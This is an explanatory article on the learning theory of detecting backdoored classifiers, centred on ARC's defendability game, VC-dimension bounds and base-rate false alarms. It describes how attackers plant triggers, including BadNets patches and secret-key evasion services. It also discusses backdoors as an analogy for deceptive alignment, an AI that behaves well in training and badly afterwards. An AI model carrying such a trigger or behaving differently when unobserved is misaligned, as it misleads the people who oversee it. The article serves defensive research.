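# Detecting backdoored classifiers: when a function class can be defended, and how this relates to learning it

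## Backdoors and the learning theory needed to reason about them

A backdoor in a machine-learning classifier is a hidden modification that changes the classifier's answer on a secret input, the trigger, and leaves nearly all its other answers unchanged. The theory of backdoor detection concerns which kinds of classifier allow a defender to recognise a trigger when it arrives, and how much computation this takes. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave the problem its present form. Most of the vocabulary comes from computational learning theory, the branch of computer science concerned with what algorithms can learn from examples and how much data and computation they need.

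*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the danger with a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. It does well when the bank tests it on held-out data. But the company has built in a way to get any application approved by changing a few of its bits, such as the least significant bits of the amount, and it sells this knowledge to customers. A cruder backdoor is enough to show why the bank's check fails. Suppose the company has changed the classifier's answer on one application in a million, and an accomplice holds one of those applications. The bank's held-out data probably contains none of them, so the test would not reveal the change.

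If the bank tests one random application, it has a 0.999999 probability of missing the altered ones. If it tests 10,000, the probability of missing them every time is 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. The bank would need roughly 693,000 tests for an even chance of finding one altered answer, and about three million for a 95% chance. Finding one helps only if the bank knows the right decision for that application, since a wrong approval looks like any other approval. The company can also make the change rarer without any disadvantage to itself. For example, if an application consists of 100 bits and every combination is equally likely, the company could alter the answer for just one combination. A tester who had checked a billion combinations a second since the beginning of the universe would have covered about one in 3,000 of them.

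### Functions, descriptions and access

The theory models the loan classifier as a function f that takes a string of n bits and returns 0 or 1. The input distribution D gives the probability that each string appears in ordinary use, and rarity always means rarity under D. Changing the answer on "one input in a million" means that a random string from D has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a different answer. A string that is common in some other setting may be very rare under D.

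Few interesting results hold for all functions on n bits, so theorems concern a representation class F, which is a set of functions together with a way of writing each one down. Formally, F is a map from strings of R(n) bits, the descriptions, to functions. The descriptions might be decision trees, Boolean circuits (networks of AND, OR and NOT gates), or the weights of a neural network. The type of description affects how long it must be. Any function can be written as a table of its outputs, but the table has 2ⁿ entries. The parity function, which is 1 when an odd number of input bits are 1, has a circuit whose size grows in proportion to n, but it needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms when written as an OR of ANDs. Descriptions also matter for backdoors because one function can have many, some easy to read and others very hard, and the attacker chooses which one the defender receives.

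A defender with white-box access sees the classifier's full description, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the outputs. The security literature often uses these terms for the attacker's access, but Goldwasser and colleagues and the later work use them for the detector's. Black-box access is weak here even when the defender chooses the inputs carefully, because under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers in Goldwasser and colleagues' construction differ. Christiano and colleagues therefore give their defender white-box access.

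The defender also gets an example oracle, Ex(f, D). Each call draws a fresh random x from D and returns the pair (x, f(x)). The defender can already compute f(x) from the description of f, but that description contains no information about which inputs are typical of D. The oracle's samples provide it.

"Efficient" means polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. At n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps finishes after a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. Kanade acknowledges in the Oxford lecture notes *Computational Learning Theory* that a polynomial-time algorithm may still be too slow to use, but considers polynomial time a good first way to separate easy problems from hard ones.

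A probability is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p. So 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ and a fixed one in a million are not. The definition suits polynomial-time testers because k tests multiply the chance of a hit by at most k, and a negligible chance times a polynomial is still negligible. If an attacker changes a 1/n¹⁰ share of inputs, a polynomial-time tester can try enough random inputs to almost certainly find one that was changed. If the share is 2⁻ⁿ, its chance of finding one is negligible.

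### Learning from examples

Leslie Valiant introduced probably approximately correct (PAC) learning in 1984. The learner knows the class F but neither the target function f nor the distribution D. It calls the example oracle some number of times and outputs a hypothesis h, its guess at f. Two parameters say how good the guess must be. Write α for the error parameter and β for the confidence parameter (the letters ε and δ have a different job in the theory of backdoors). An algorithm PAC learns F if, for every f in F, every D and every choice of α and β, it outputs with probability at least 1 − β a hypothesis satisfying

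Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ α, for x drawn from D.

Learning is efficient if the algorithm runs in time polynomial in n, 1/α and 1/β, and h is computable in polynomial time.

Both allowances are unavoidable. β is needed because the oracle may return a very unrepresentative sample, and α is needed because some inputs are rare. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) explains that finding an exactly correct hypothesis could require seeing every possible instance, just to rule out "corner cases". Kanade similarly notes that two target functions may be identical except on one very unlikely instance. A classifier and its backdoored version can differ in the same way, so a backdoor can fall within the error that PAC learning allows.

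A small case shows the definition at work. A conjunction returns 1 exactly when certain bits have certain values, say bit 1 is 1 and bit 3 is 0. The learner starts with all 2n possible conditions, including the contradictory pairs. Whenever the oracle returns an example with label 1, the learner crosses out every condition that the example violates. It never crosses out a condition that really belongs to f, and what remains at the end agrees with every example so far. Servedio gives a general bound for any learner that always finds a hypothesis consistent with its sample: if it chooses from a finite set H of hypotheses, then

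m = (1/α) · (ln |H| + ln(1/β))

examples are enough. There are 3ⁿ conjunctions, since each bit can be required to be 1, required to be 0, or ignored. With n = 100 and α = β = 0.01 the bound comes to about 11,450 examples, out of 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs.

The proof repeats the bank's calculation. A hypothesis that errs on more than an α share of inputs agrees with all m random examples with probability below (1 − α)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−αm). Summing this bound over all such hypotheses in H and requiring the total to be below β gives the formula. Random examples therefore quickly eliminate functions that are often wrong. They are nearly useless against a function that is wrong on one input in a million, so good performance on a test set is sound evidence of accuracy but almost no evidence about backdoors.

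The bound applies to the number of examples, not to computing time. Servedio points out that the class of all polynomial-size circuits needs only polynomially many examples, because each circuit has a description of polynomial length. For many classes, though, finding a circuit that fits the examples appears to be intractable. Which classes can be defended against backdoors also depends heavily on whether the defender has unlimited computing time.

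### VC dimension

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, is a better measure of how hard a class is to learn than the number of functions in it. That number is uninformative when the class is infinite, and it overstates the difficulty when a large class contains only functions that differ slightly from one another. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to those points, some function in the class produces that assignment. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. To prove that it equals d, one shows that the class shatters at least one set of size d and no set of size d + 1.

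*Growth Functions and VC Dimension* (Sutherland, 2025) works out the VC dimension d of thresholds on a line, the functions that return 1 from some cut-off a upwards and 0 below it. Thresholds can shatter one point, since a cut-off below the point gives 1 and a cut-off above it gives 0. They cannot shatter two points p < q, because no threshold returns 1 at p and 0 at q, so d = 1.

An interval classifier returns 1 between its two end points and 0 outside them. For two points p < q, an interval can cover both, only p, only q, or neither, so all four assignments are possible. For three points p < q < r, the assignment 1, 0, 1 is impossible, because any interval that contains p and r also contains q. So the VC dimension d is 2.

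If n-bit strings are read as whole numbers, there are more than 2ⁿ different thresholds, but the VC dimension d is still 1. At the other extreme, the class of all functions on n bits shatters the entire input space, so d = 2ⁿ. A class must contain at least 2ᵈ functions to shatter d points, so if its functions have R(n)-bit descriptions, d is at most R(n). ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, an informal companion to the 2024 paper, states that the VC dimension of neural networks is similar to their number of parameters, and that the resulting guarantees are notoriously weak.

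The VC dimension d of a function class controls how many random examples a learner needs when computing time is unlimited. Ben-David (2015), in *2 Notes on Classes with Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension 1*, restates the central theorem that a class is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Every class on n-bit strings has finite VC dimension, so the question is how quickly d grows with n.

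Shattering also affects how hard a backdoor is to notice. To change a threshold function's answer at a chosen point, an attacker has to move the cut-off past that point, which also changes the answer for every input in between. This makes the backdoor easy to notice unless the point was already close to the cut-off. On a shattered set, the attacker can flip the answer at one point and keep the answers at all the others, using a function that is still in the class. The larger the shattered set, the smaller the fraction of its answers that this changes.

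### Learning, testing and repairing

A learner produces a function from examples, whereas a tester is given a function that someone else produced and must answer a question about it. The tester may ask whether anyone has tampered with the model, or whether a particular input is a trigger. Christiano and colleagues study the second question, called runtime detection, largely because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that whole-model detection can be computationally infeasible even with white-box access. Repairing a model also requires recovering the original behaviour, either as a complete clean function or as the correct answer on the input at hand.

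For 0/1 classifiers, runtime detection and repair at a single input are the same problem, as Christiano and colleagues note. If a defender can work out what the original function would have returned on an input, they can compare it with the classifier's answer to tell whether the input is a trigger. Conversely, a defender who knows that an input is a trigger can recover the original answer by swapping 0 and 1. Repairing the whole function is a larger task.

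There are decent reasons to suspect that testing is easier than learning. The defender can't trust the supplied function on every input, but knows that it is, in the authors' words, "close to f overall". If the attacker has changed at most one answer in a million, a PAC learner with an error parameter of 1% could return the supplied function as its hypothesis. The defender needs only one more bit of information, about one input. The defender can also label examples by running the supplied function, including on inputs of the defender's own choosing, which an ordinary PAC learner cannot do. Very few of those labels will be wrong, and a random sample of 10,000 will contain no altered answers about 99% of the time. The rarity of altered answers, which defeated the bank's test, therefore helps the defender here. A white-box defender may also be able to tell from the function's description how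 it arrived at its answer, without doing any learning.

None of this proves that testing is easier. A classifier that is accurate on average can still be wrong on the one input that matters, and an attacker chooses where the errors go. Also, if two functions in the class differ on a single input, either could be the original and the other the tampered copy. The defender cannot tell which is which, even with unlimited computation, unless something in the set-up distinguishes them.

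### From poisoned data to arbitrary changes

Early experiments planted backdoors through data poisoning, in which an attacker adds altered examples to the training set and the model is then trained as usual. The street-sign classifier in *BadNets* (2017) performed well on the user's validation images but mistook a stop sign with a special sticker on it for a speed limit sign. The backdoor could survive retraining for a different task, where the trigger cut accuracy by 25% on average. Later experimenters altered the weights of trained networks, first with a data-driven search and then by hand.

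Theory lagged behind this shift. According to Christiano and colleagues, most of it still referred to a particular training set and so concentrated on poisoning. Their 2025 paper at the Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science conference (ITCS) drops the training set and lets the attacker replace the function with any other member of the class F. The defender can't rely on finding bad training examples, because there may never have been any. Whether defence is possible then depends on F and on the remaining restrictions: the new function must agree with the old one on all but a small share ε of inputs, and it must differ from the old one on a trigger chosen at random rather than by the attacker.

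## The defendability game: validity, confidence and the random trigger

Christiano and colleagues define defendability through a game between an attacker and a defender. The defender first commits to a detector, an algorithm that takes a classifier and an input and outputs accept or reject. The attacker knows this algorithm, so the detector can't rely on its method staying secret. If the detector makes random choices, the attacker knows their probabilities but can't predict their outcomes.

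For a class F of 0/1 classifiers on n-bit inputs, the game continues in five steps:

1. The attacker chooses the input distribution D and the original function f, which must belong to F.
2. A random draw from D gives the trigger x*.
3. The attacker looks at x* and chooses the backdoored function f*, which must also belong to F.
4. A fair coin decides what the detector receives: either f with a fresh random input x from D, or f* with x*.
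5. The detector accepts or rejects.

The detector receives a description of a function f′, an input x′, the answer f′(x′), the values of ε and δ, and access to the example oracle Ex(f′, D). The oracle labels its examples with f′, so if the coin has picked the backdoored function, the labels include that function's altered answers. The detector never sees the other function. In the bank's case, the bank has one classifier, one loan application and a supply of typical applications, and it must decide whether the company altered the classifier to change its answer on that application.

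The attack counts only if f* is ε-valid, which means that

Pr[f*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for x drawn from D, but f*(x*) ≠ f(x*).

So the backdoor must rarely change the classifier's output, but it must change it on the trigger. The detector wins if it accepts (f, x) or rejects (f*, x*). If it receives (f*, x*) and f* is not ε-valid, it wins whatever it outputs, so a trigger that fails to change the classifier's output never counts against it. In practice, missing such a trigger does count against a detector. For example, *SpecGuard* (2026), a runtime backdoor detector for language models, misses inputs that contain a trigger but don't set off the backdoor, although at most 0.3% of triggered queries looked clean in the main experiments.

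For functions with real-valued outputs, Christiano and colleagues suggest the conditions E[(f*(x) − f(x))²] ≤ ε and |f*(x*) − f(x*)| ≥ 1. With outputs of 0 and 1, these reduce to the original conditions, because the squared difference is 1 where the functions disagree and 0 elsewhere.

The rule that the attacker loses if f* is invalid can be enough for a detector to win. With threshold functions, for example, moving the cut-off past x* also changes every answer in between, so f* is ε-valid only if the inputs in between have a total probability of at most ε. The inputs close enough to the cut-off have a combined probability of at most ε on each side, so x* is one of them with probability at most 2ε. A detector that accepts everything loses only if x* is one of these inputs and the coin then picks the tampered pair, which happens with probability at most ε. If ε is one in a million, this detector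 wins with probability at least 0.999999.

### The order of the choices

A class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detector wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The attacker has no particular algorithm and no limit on computing time. The word is shorthand for the worst case, and Christiano and colleagues also give the definition without it. There is a detector A such that, for every distribution D and every f in F,

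E over x* ∼ D of [ min over f* in F of Pr(A wins) ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The detector is chosen before D and f, so a single detector must work for every D and f. The function f is chosen before x* is drawn, so it can't depend on the trigger. The minimum over f* is inside the expectation over x*, so the attacker can choose the most damaging f* for each trigger.

The game is interesting only if the attacker chooses f before learning x* and f* afterwards. If the attacker had to choose f* before learning x*, the two functions would differ at x* with probability at most ε, because they differ on at most an ε share of inputs. A detector that accepts everything would then win with probability at least 1 − ε/2 for any class. If the attacker could instead choose f after learning x*, the defender would do no better than a coin toss even on some very simple classes.

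### What a confidence of 1 − δ guarantees

Because the coin is fair, the detector's chance of winning is the average of its success rates in the two cases:

Pr(A wins) = ½ (1 − false-alarm rate) + ½ (1 − miss rate).

The false-alarm rate is the probability of rejecting (f, x). The miss rate is the probability that f* is ε-valid and the detector accepts (f*, x*). If the detector wins with probability at least 1 − δ, the two rates add up to at most 2δ. With a confidence of 99.5%, for example, they add up to at most 1%, so a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate must have a miss rate of zero.

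A detector that accepts everything wins whenever the coin picks the honest pair, so the baseline confidence is 50%. A confidence of 60% is therefore weak, because it allows the two error rates to add up to 80%.

The miss rate is an average over all triggers, including those for which the attacker has no valid f*. A confidence of 1 − δ therefore means that an input drawn at random from D is unlikely to be one on which the attacker can plant a valid backdoor undetected. It does not guarantee that the detector catches nearly all valid backdoors. In the threshold example, the detector that accepts everything misses every valid backdoor, yet its miss rate is at most 2ε.

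The definition also limits false alarms on ordinary applications when the company has tampered with the classifier. The bank would run its detector on every application, and nearly all of these would be ordinary ones evaluated by f*. The game doesn't test this combination directly, because it pairs ordinary inputs with f, and f* with the trigger. But the guarantee holds for every original function in F, and f* is itself in F. If the attacker had chosen f* in step 1, with the same D, the detector would have received f* with an ordinary input in half of all games. Its false-alarm rate on f* is therefore also at most 2δ. This rate is an average over D, so the definition allows a detector to turn away the same small group of applicants every time.

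### Rare triggers and false alarms

The fair coin is only a way of scoring the detector and doesn't reflect how often triggers arrive, which might be once in a million inputs. Suppose a detector catches every trigger and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary inputs. If one input in a million is a trigger, the detector flags it along with about 10,000 ordinary inputs, so a flagged input has roughly a one in 10,000 chance of being the trigger.

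This is still a hundred times the chance before the alarm, so the alarm is real evidence, but it is hard for the bank to act on. If the bank reversed the answer at every alarm, it would correct one decision for about every 10,000 it overturned that the company had never tampered with. If it sent flagged applications to a human reviewer instead, it would pay for about 10,000 unnecessary reviews per trigger. To have only one false alarm for each true one, the bank needs a false-alarm rate of about one in a million, which the definition guarantees only when δ is 0.0000005 or less.

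Builders of intrusion detectors have long known this arithmetic. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in the performance of such systems. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, adds that useful alarms may in some cases require an unattainably low false-alarm rate.

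Recent detectors for AI systems have the same problem at much higher attack rates. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector had an AUROC of 0.879, so it scored a random attacked run above a random clean run about 88% of the time. When 2% of runs contained an attack, it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, its estimated precision was 0.0040, or about 250 false alerts for every true one. These detectors are designed to detect hijacked agents rather than backdoors, but the calculation is the same.

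The same experiments showed that precision depends on which clean runs go into the test, because several detectors flagged difficult clean runs more often than easy ones. The defendability game bounds false alarms only for inputs drawn from D, so the bound stops applying if the bank's applicants change and D no longer describes them. *SpecGuard* raises an alarm when a second "draft" model fails to predict the main model's output. Most of its false alarms come from clean queries on which the draft model naturally does badly, typically those with short answers, so a threshold set for one kind of traffic can be wrong for another. The example oracle helps the defender here if its samples come from current traffic.

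### Why f must come before the trigger

The definition of ε-validity is symmetric, so if f* is a valid backdoored version of f for the trigger x*, then f is also a valid backdoored version of f* for x*. Only the random draw of x* distinguishes the two functions. The attacker chooses f before the draw, so f is independent of x*, but chooses f* afterwards to fit x*. The detector can therefore look for signs that the attacker fitted the function to the input.

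Christiano and colleagues show how much this matters using a class of indicator functions. The indicator function I_a returns 1 on the input a and 0 on every other input. For n = 10, there are 1,024 inputs and 1,024 such functions. Any two of them differ on exactly two inputs, which is 2/1,024, or about 0.2%, of the distribution D if D is uniform. So if ε is at least 1/512, any f* that changes the answer on x* is ε-valid. The class is very simple, with a VC dimension d of 1.

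Suppose the attacker can see the trigger x* before choosing f. The attacker takes f = I_x*, which returns 1 on the trigger, and f* = I_b for a random input b. The backdoor then removes the original function's unusual behaviour on the trigger, because f* returns 0 there. Whether the coin picks the honest pair or the tampered pair, the detector receives a random indicator function and an unrelated random input.

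With probability 1/1,024, b equals x*, which would make f and f* the same function. When this happens, the attacker keeps f* = I_x* and chooses f at random from the other indicator functions. The two functions still disagree on x*, and with this change both pairs are exactly uniform over all 1,024 × 1,024 combinations of function and input. No detector can tell the pairs apart, so every detector wins with probability ½.

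(The definition speaks of the worst attacker and not of a random one, but this makes no difference. If a detector wins half the time on average over the attacker's random choices, then some fixed set of choices holds it to half or less.)

Under the real rules the attacker must commit to some f = I_a before learning x*. With probability 1,023/1,024, x* is not a. In that case f returns 0 on x*, so f* must return 1 there, and the only indicator function that does so is I_x*. This gives the defender an easy test, which is to reject if f′(x′) = 1 and accept otherwise. On the honest pair the test goes wrong only if the fresh input happens to be a, which has probability 1/1,024. On the tampered pair it goes wrong only if x* happens to be a, which also has probability 1/1,024. The attacker can then switch to any other indicator function, and the answer on x* becomes 0. The detector's chance of winning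 is therefore

½ · 1,023/1,024 + ½ · 1,023/1,024 = 1,023/1,024,

or about 99.9%. No detector can improve on this against an attacker who picks a at random, along with a random replacement in the rare case that x* = a. The classes, the distribution and the permitted amount of tampering are the same in both versions of the game. Only the order of two moves has changed.

The easy test relies on D being uniform. If the attacker put nearly all of D's probability on the input a, the test would reject nearly every ordinary input. The defender can repair the test by rejecting only when f′(x′) = 1 and x′ is also rare in the oracle's samples. An ε-valid f* can't return 1 on a common trigger where f returned 0, since it would then differ from f too often. So the repaired test still catches the backdoor, and both of its error rates stay at roughly ε or below.

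### Dropping the other rules

Letting the attacker choose the trigger hurts the detector at least as much as showing the attacker the trigger before it chooses f. The attacker could draw x* from D privately and then choose f to suit it, as before. Even an attacker who had to commit to f first would do very well in the indicator class. It could pick a at random, take f = I_a, name a as the trigger, and replace f with I_b for some other random b. In either case the detector sees a random indicator function and an apparently unrelated input, so it wins with probability at most about 0.5005. Under the real rules, the attacker can do this only when the randomly drawn trigger is a, which has probability 1/1,024.

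ARC states that a defender could "in general" do no better than chance if the attacker chose the trigger, and the qualification is needed. Take a class with only two functions, which differ on a single input z. The attacker has to use z as the trigger, and z must be rare under D for the backdoor to be valid. The defender can reject z whenever it is rare, and will seldom raise a false alarm. To reduce the defender to chance, the attacker needs enough similar functions that the trigger can look like any other input.

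Allowing f* to leave the class matters less. Suppose f must still belong to F but f* can be any function. A defender with unlimited computing time can check whether f′ belongs to F and reject it if it doesn't. The original function always passes this check, so the check never causes a wrong rejection. The defence Christiano and colleagues construct for such a defender doesn't need the check, because their proof uses only the fact that f belongs to F. But an efficient defender may be unable to do the check, because it can be very hard to tell from a complicated circuit what kind of function it computes.

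The defender loses the bound on false alarms for a tampered classifier on ordinary inputs, because the argument for that bound relied on f* being a possible original function. A detector that made the membership check would reject every application the bank put through such a classifier. The detector would be right about the classifier, but the bank would have no classifier it could use.

If f can also be any function, the detector can do no better than guess. The attacker chooses f's answer on each input by tossing a coin, and makes f* by reversing only the answer on x*. The answers of f* are then just as random as those of f, so the detector receives a random function and a random input whichever pair it is given, and wins half the time. The class F matters mainly because it limits which functions an honest classifier can be.

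The limit ε is also necessary. Without it, f* could be any function in F that disagrees with f on the trigger. Suppose a class contains two different functions, which disagree on some input z. The attacker chooses a D that always returns z, picks one of the two functions at random as f, and uses the other as f*. The detector receives z and one of the two functions, each with probability ½, whether or not the function it receives is backdoored, so it wins half the time. This attack requires two different functions, and Christiano and colleagues likewise make an exception for trivial cases when they note that no class is defendable with high confidence for every ε. Here f* differs from f on 100% of the inputs that D produces, so any ε below 1 rules the attack out. Longer lists of inputs allow subtler attacks, which only a much smaller ε rules out.

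### Attackers who choose their triggers

Most known attackers choose the trigger rather than drawing it at random. *BadNets*, as formulated in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026), replaces a patch of the image with a white square. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, lists more elaborate trigger conditions from attacks on language models, including sentence templates, writing styles and statistical patterns spread over many words. An attacker who controls such a condition can make a new trigger each time the defender blocks an old one. Kaneko concludes that the defender has to recover the condition itself, whereas the detector in the defendability game only has to judge one input.

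The random trigger describes some attackers better than others. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax office that buys a fraud classifier from a dishonest company. The company could compile a secret whitelist of favoured people whose filings always pass. The random draw describes this attack poorly, because the company chooses the triggers. The company could instead sell a tax evasion service, in which a small change to any filing, such as writing the address differently, makes the classifier approve it. The company can't choose its customers, so its method has to work for whoever turns up, much as the attacker's method in the game has to work for whatever trigger is drawn.

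The match is still imperfect. The service has to deliver the classifier before the customers arrive, while the attacker in the game sees the trigger first and can tailor f* to it. The company also computes the customer's altered filing with a secret key, rather than drawing it at random from the filings that people normally submit.

ARC defends the rule as a simplification. Its researchers wanted to model AI systems that behave well in training and badly afterwards, where the difference between the two functions would lie in the system's internal reasoning. They found this hard to formalise, so they used the random trigger as a much simpler stand-in. They think that an attacker with no constraints always wins, and that any particular constraint may be unrealistic. They also concede that their analogy fails at this rule, and that a detector may succeed because of the rule.

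How much the random-trigger rule helps the defender depends on how freely the attacker could otherwise choose the trigger. The miss rate is an average over D, and an attacker who can pick the trigger will choose inputs where the detector is weakest. If the attacker's way of choosing makes no input more than k times as likely as it is under D, the miss rate can rise by at most a factor of k, to 2kδ. If the accomplice is a random member of a group that makes up 1% of the bank's applicants, k is 100, and a detector with δ = 0.00001 still misses at most 0.2% of the time. But if the attacker can name one application out of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely ones, k is 2¹⁰⁰ and the bound is useless.

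White squares are even worse for the defender. If no ordinary photograph has one, images with the square have probability zero under D, so a backdoor that affects only those images meets the rarity condition with ε = 0. An attacker with ε = 0 never has a valid move in the game, because a trigger drawn from D is never an input where the functions differ. High confidence in the game is therefore no evidence that a detector would flag the square.

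The objection is much weaker against results showing that a class can't be defended. An attacker who can choose the trigger can choose it at random, so a class that is indefensible against random triggers remains indefensible when the attacker has more freedom. The attacker's other powers could weaken these results, though. In the game, the attacker also designs the honest classifier and the population of inputs, whereas the company that sells the bank a classifier doesn't usually decide who applies for loans. ARC describes letting the attacker design both as worst-case assumptions.

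ARC suggests several other ways to break the symmetry between f and f*. The rules could require f to come from training on a dataset, or limit the attacker's computing power. They could let the attacker choose the trigger as long as it satisfies some condition that takes a lot of computation to check. Or they could give the defender a record of the attacker's computation, which would correspond to watching a model being trained.

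Goldwasser and colleagues in effect swap the roles of nature and the attacker. In their 2024 model, nature supplies the input distribution and the true labels, and the attacker chooses the input x*. The defender has only black-box access to the classifier, and the true labels may be noisy and need not exactly match any function in a fixed class. The defender must produce a "canonical" answer, one that is accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not anyone has tampered with the classifier. It therefore doesn't need to work out what the original classifier would have answered or decide which of two similar functions came first. But Goldwasser and colleagues have to assume that the true labels have a suitable structure, such as being close to a linear function of the input, and the defender may be unable to verify this.

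## With unlimited computing time, VC dimension decides

For a defender with unlimited computing time, two numbers almost settle the defendability game: the VC dimension d of the class and the tampering limit ε. Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest confidence any detector can reach is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε))

as d grows. The symbol Θ(dε) stands for some quantity between two fixed multiples of dε. The confidence never drops below 1/2, because a detector can always guess.

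The full proof gives the two multiples. For every detector, some attacker limits the detector's chance of winning to at most max(1/2, 1 − (d − 1)ε/2). There is also a detector that wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε against every attacker.

Suppose the bank's classifier looks only at the requested amount and approves the loan if the amount falls within any of up to five ranges. This class has VC dimension d = 10. Five ranges can produce any labeling of ten different amounts, because ten labels contain at most five separate runs of 1s, but eleven amounts with alternating labels 1, 0, 1, …, 1 would need six ranges. If the company can change at most one answer in 10,000 (ε = 0.0001), the best possible confidence is between 0.985 and 0.99955. For other values of ε, the two bounds are as follows.

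| ε | dε | Some detector achieves at least | No detector exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.955 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.9955 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.985 | 0.99955 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.9985 | 0.999955 |

Multiplying the VC dimension d by ten has about the same effect as letting the attacker change ten times as many answers. For a family of classes whose VC dimension grows with the input length n, the defender's confidence tends to 1 exactly when ε = o(1/d), that is, when dε tends to 0. If d = n², for example, then ε = 1/n³ gives dε = 1/n, so the confidence tends to 1. With ε = 1/n², dε stays at 1, and the attacker can keep every detector close to random guessing.

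### How the attacker uses a shattered set

The attacker works with ten amounts that the class shatters. For each of the 1,024 ways of labelling them, it fixes one classifier in F that produces that labelling. It then picks one of the ten amounts, s, and designs D to contain only these ten, with s making up 99.91% of applications and each of the other nine 0.01%. The attacker chooses the original function f at random from the 512 fixed classifiers that return 0 on s.

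With probability 0.9991, the trigger x* is s, which is too common to tamper with, so the attacker gives up and sets f* = f. This f* isn't valid, so the detector wins whatever it outputs. With probability 0.0009, x* is one of the nine rare amounts. The attacker then sets f* to the fixed classifier that differs from f on x* and agrees with f on the rest of the ten. Since x* has probability 0.0001, f* is ε-valid.

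Now suppose the detector receives a rare amount. If the pair is honest, the classifier's answers on the nine rare amounts are nine fair coin tosses. If the pair is tampered, the attacker has turned over one of the coins, and the result is still nine fair coin tosses. The classifier and the amount have the same joint distribution in both cases, so the detector is right half the time. White-box access doesn't help, because the attacker uses the same description for a given labelling in both cases. More computation doesn't help either. The detector's overall chance of winning is at most

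0.9991 + ½ · 0.0009 = 0.99955.

For a general class, the attacker gives each of d − 1 shattered inputs probability ε, for a total of p = (d − 1)ε. The detector then wins with probability at most (1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − (d − 1)ε/2. If (d − 1)ε is 1 or more, the attacker spreads D evenly over the d − 1 inputs and gives s probability 0, so no detector wins with probability above 1/2.

The attacker needs the common amount s because of the limit ε. If the attacker spread D evenly over all ten amounts, each would have probability 0.1, a thousand times too much for a valid change. Putting the surplus probability on s uses up one of the d shattered inputs, so the bound contains d − 1. The attacker cannot avoid this loss for some classes, such as the class that contains only the two constant functions. This class has d = 1, but its functions disagree on every input, so for any ε below 1 the attacker has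 no valid f* and a detector that accepts everything always wins.

At the other extreme, the class of all functions on n bits has d = 2ⁿ, so the attacker needs to change only one input in 2ⁿ. With n = 10 and ε = 1/1,024, the bound is 0.5005. This agrees with the earlier attack in which the company chose every answer by tossing a coin.

Nearly all of the bank's 0.99955 comes from games in which the attacker has no valid move. In the other games, no detector does better than chance. But the attacker needed a very unusual population of loan applicants, and the same function class may be much easier to defend on the applications a real bank receives.

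### Predicting a single answer

The defender can detect a trigger by comparing f′(x′) with the original answer f(x′), so the task is to predict that one answer.

A prediction strategy is an algorithm that receives random labelled examples of f and one further input x, and outputs a guess at f(x). Its error rate is the probability that the guess is wrong, averaged over the examples, over x drawn from D and over the strategy's own random choices. Unlike a PAC learner, it doesn't have to produce a hypothesis, and the error rate alone measures its performance, instead of the pair α and β.

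David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth proved in 1994 that every class has a prediction strategy that uses m − 1 examples and has an error rate of at most

d/m

for every D and every f in the class. With d = 10 and 2,000 examples, m is 2,001 and the error rate is at most 0.5%.

Their argument treats the m − 1 examples and the new input x as one group of m inputs. They all come independently from D, so x is equally likely to be any member of the group. It is then enough to show that predicting each label in turn from the others produces at most d errors in total.

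The strategy first lists every labelling of the m inputs that some function in the class produces. When it sees all the labels except one, at most two labellings on the list fit. If only one fits, the prediction is certain to be right. If two fit, they differ only in the hidden label, and the strategy has to choose between them. *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* (2021) describes the one-inclusion graph, which has a node for each labelling on the list and an edge between any two that differ in exactly one label. The strategy decides in advance which end of each edge it will predict. Haussler and his co-authors showed that it can always make these choices so that, for every labelling, it picks the other end on at most d of that labelling's edges. The true labelling is one of the nodes, so hiding its labels one at a time produces at most d errors.

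This is easy to check for thresholds on a line, which have d = 1. Four points in increasing order have five possible labellings: 0000, 0001, 0011, 0111 and 1111. These form a chain with four edges. Suppose the strategy predicts 1 whenever two labellings fit, and the true labelling is 0011. If the first label is hidden, only 0 fits, because 1011 isn't a threshold. The fourth label is also determined by the other three. If the third is hidden, both 0001 and 0011 fit, and the strategy correctly predicts 1. If the second is hidden, both 0011 and 0111 fit, and it wrongly predicts 1. It makes one error in four, which equals the bound d/m.

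Li, Long and Srinivasan showed in *The one-inclusion graph algorithm is near-optimal for the prediction model of learning* that d/m is within a factor of 1 + o(1) of the best general bound any algorithm can have. The strategy's predictions on different inputs don't have to come from a single function in the class. *Adversarial Online Classification with a Preview* (2026) attributes the strategy's advantage over the usual method, which picks the function in the class with the fewest errors on the sample, to this freedom.

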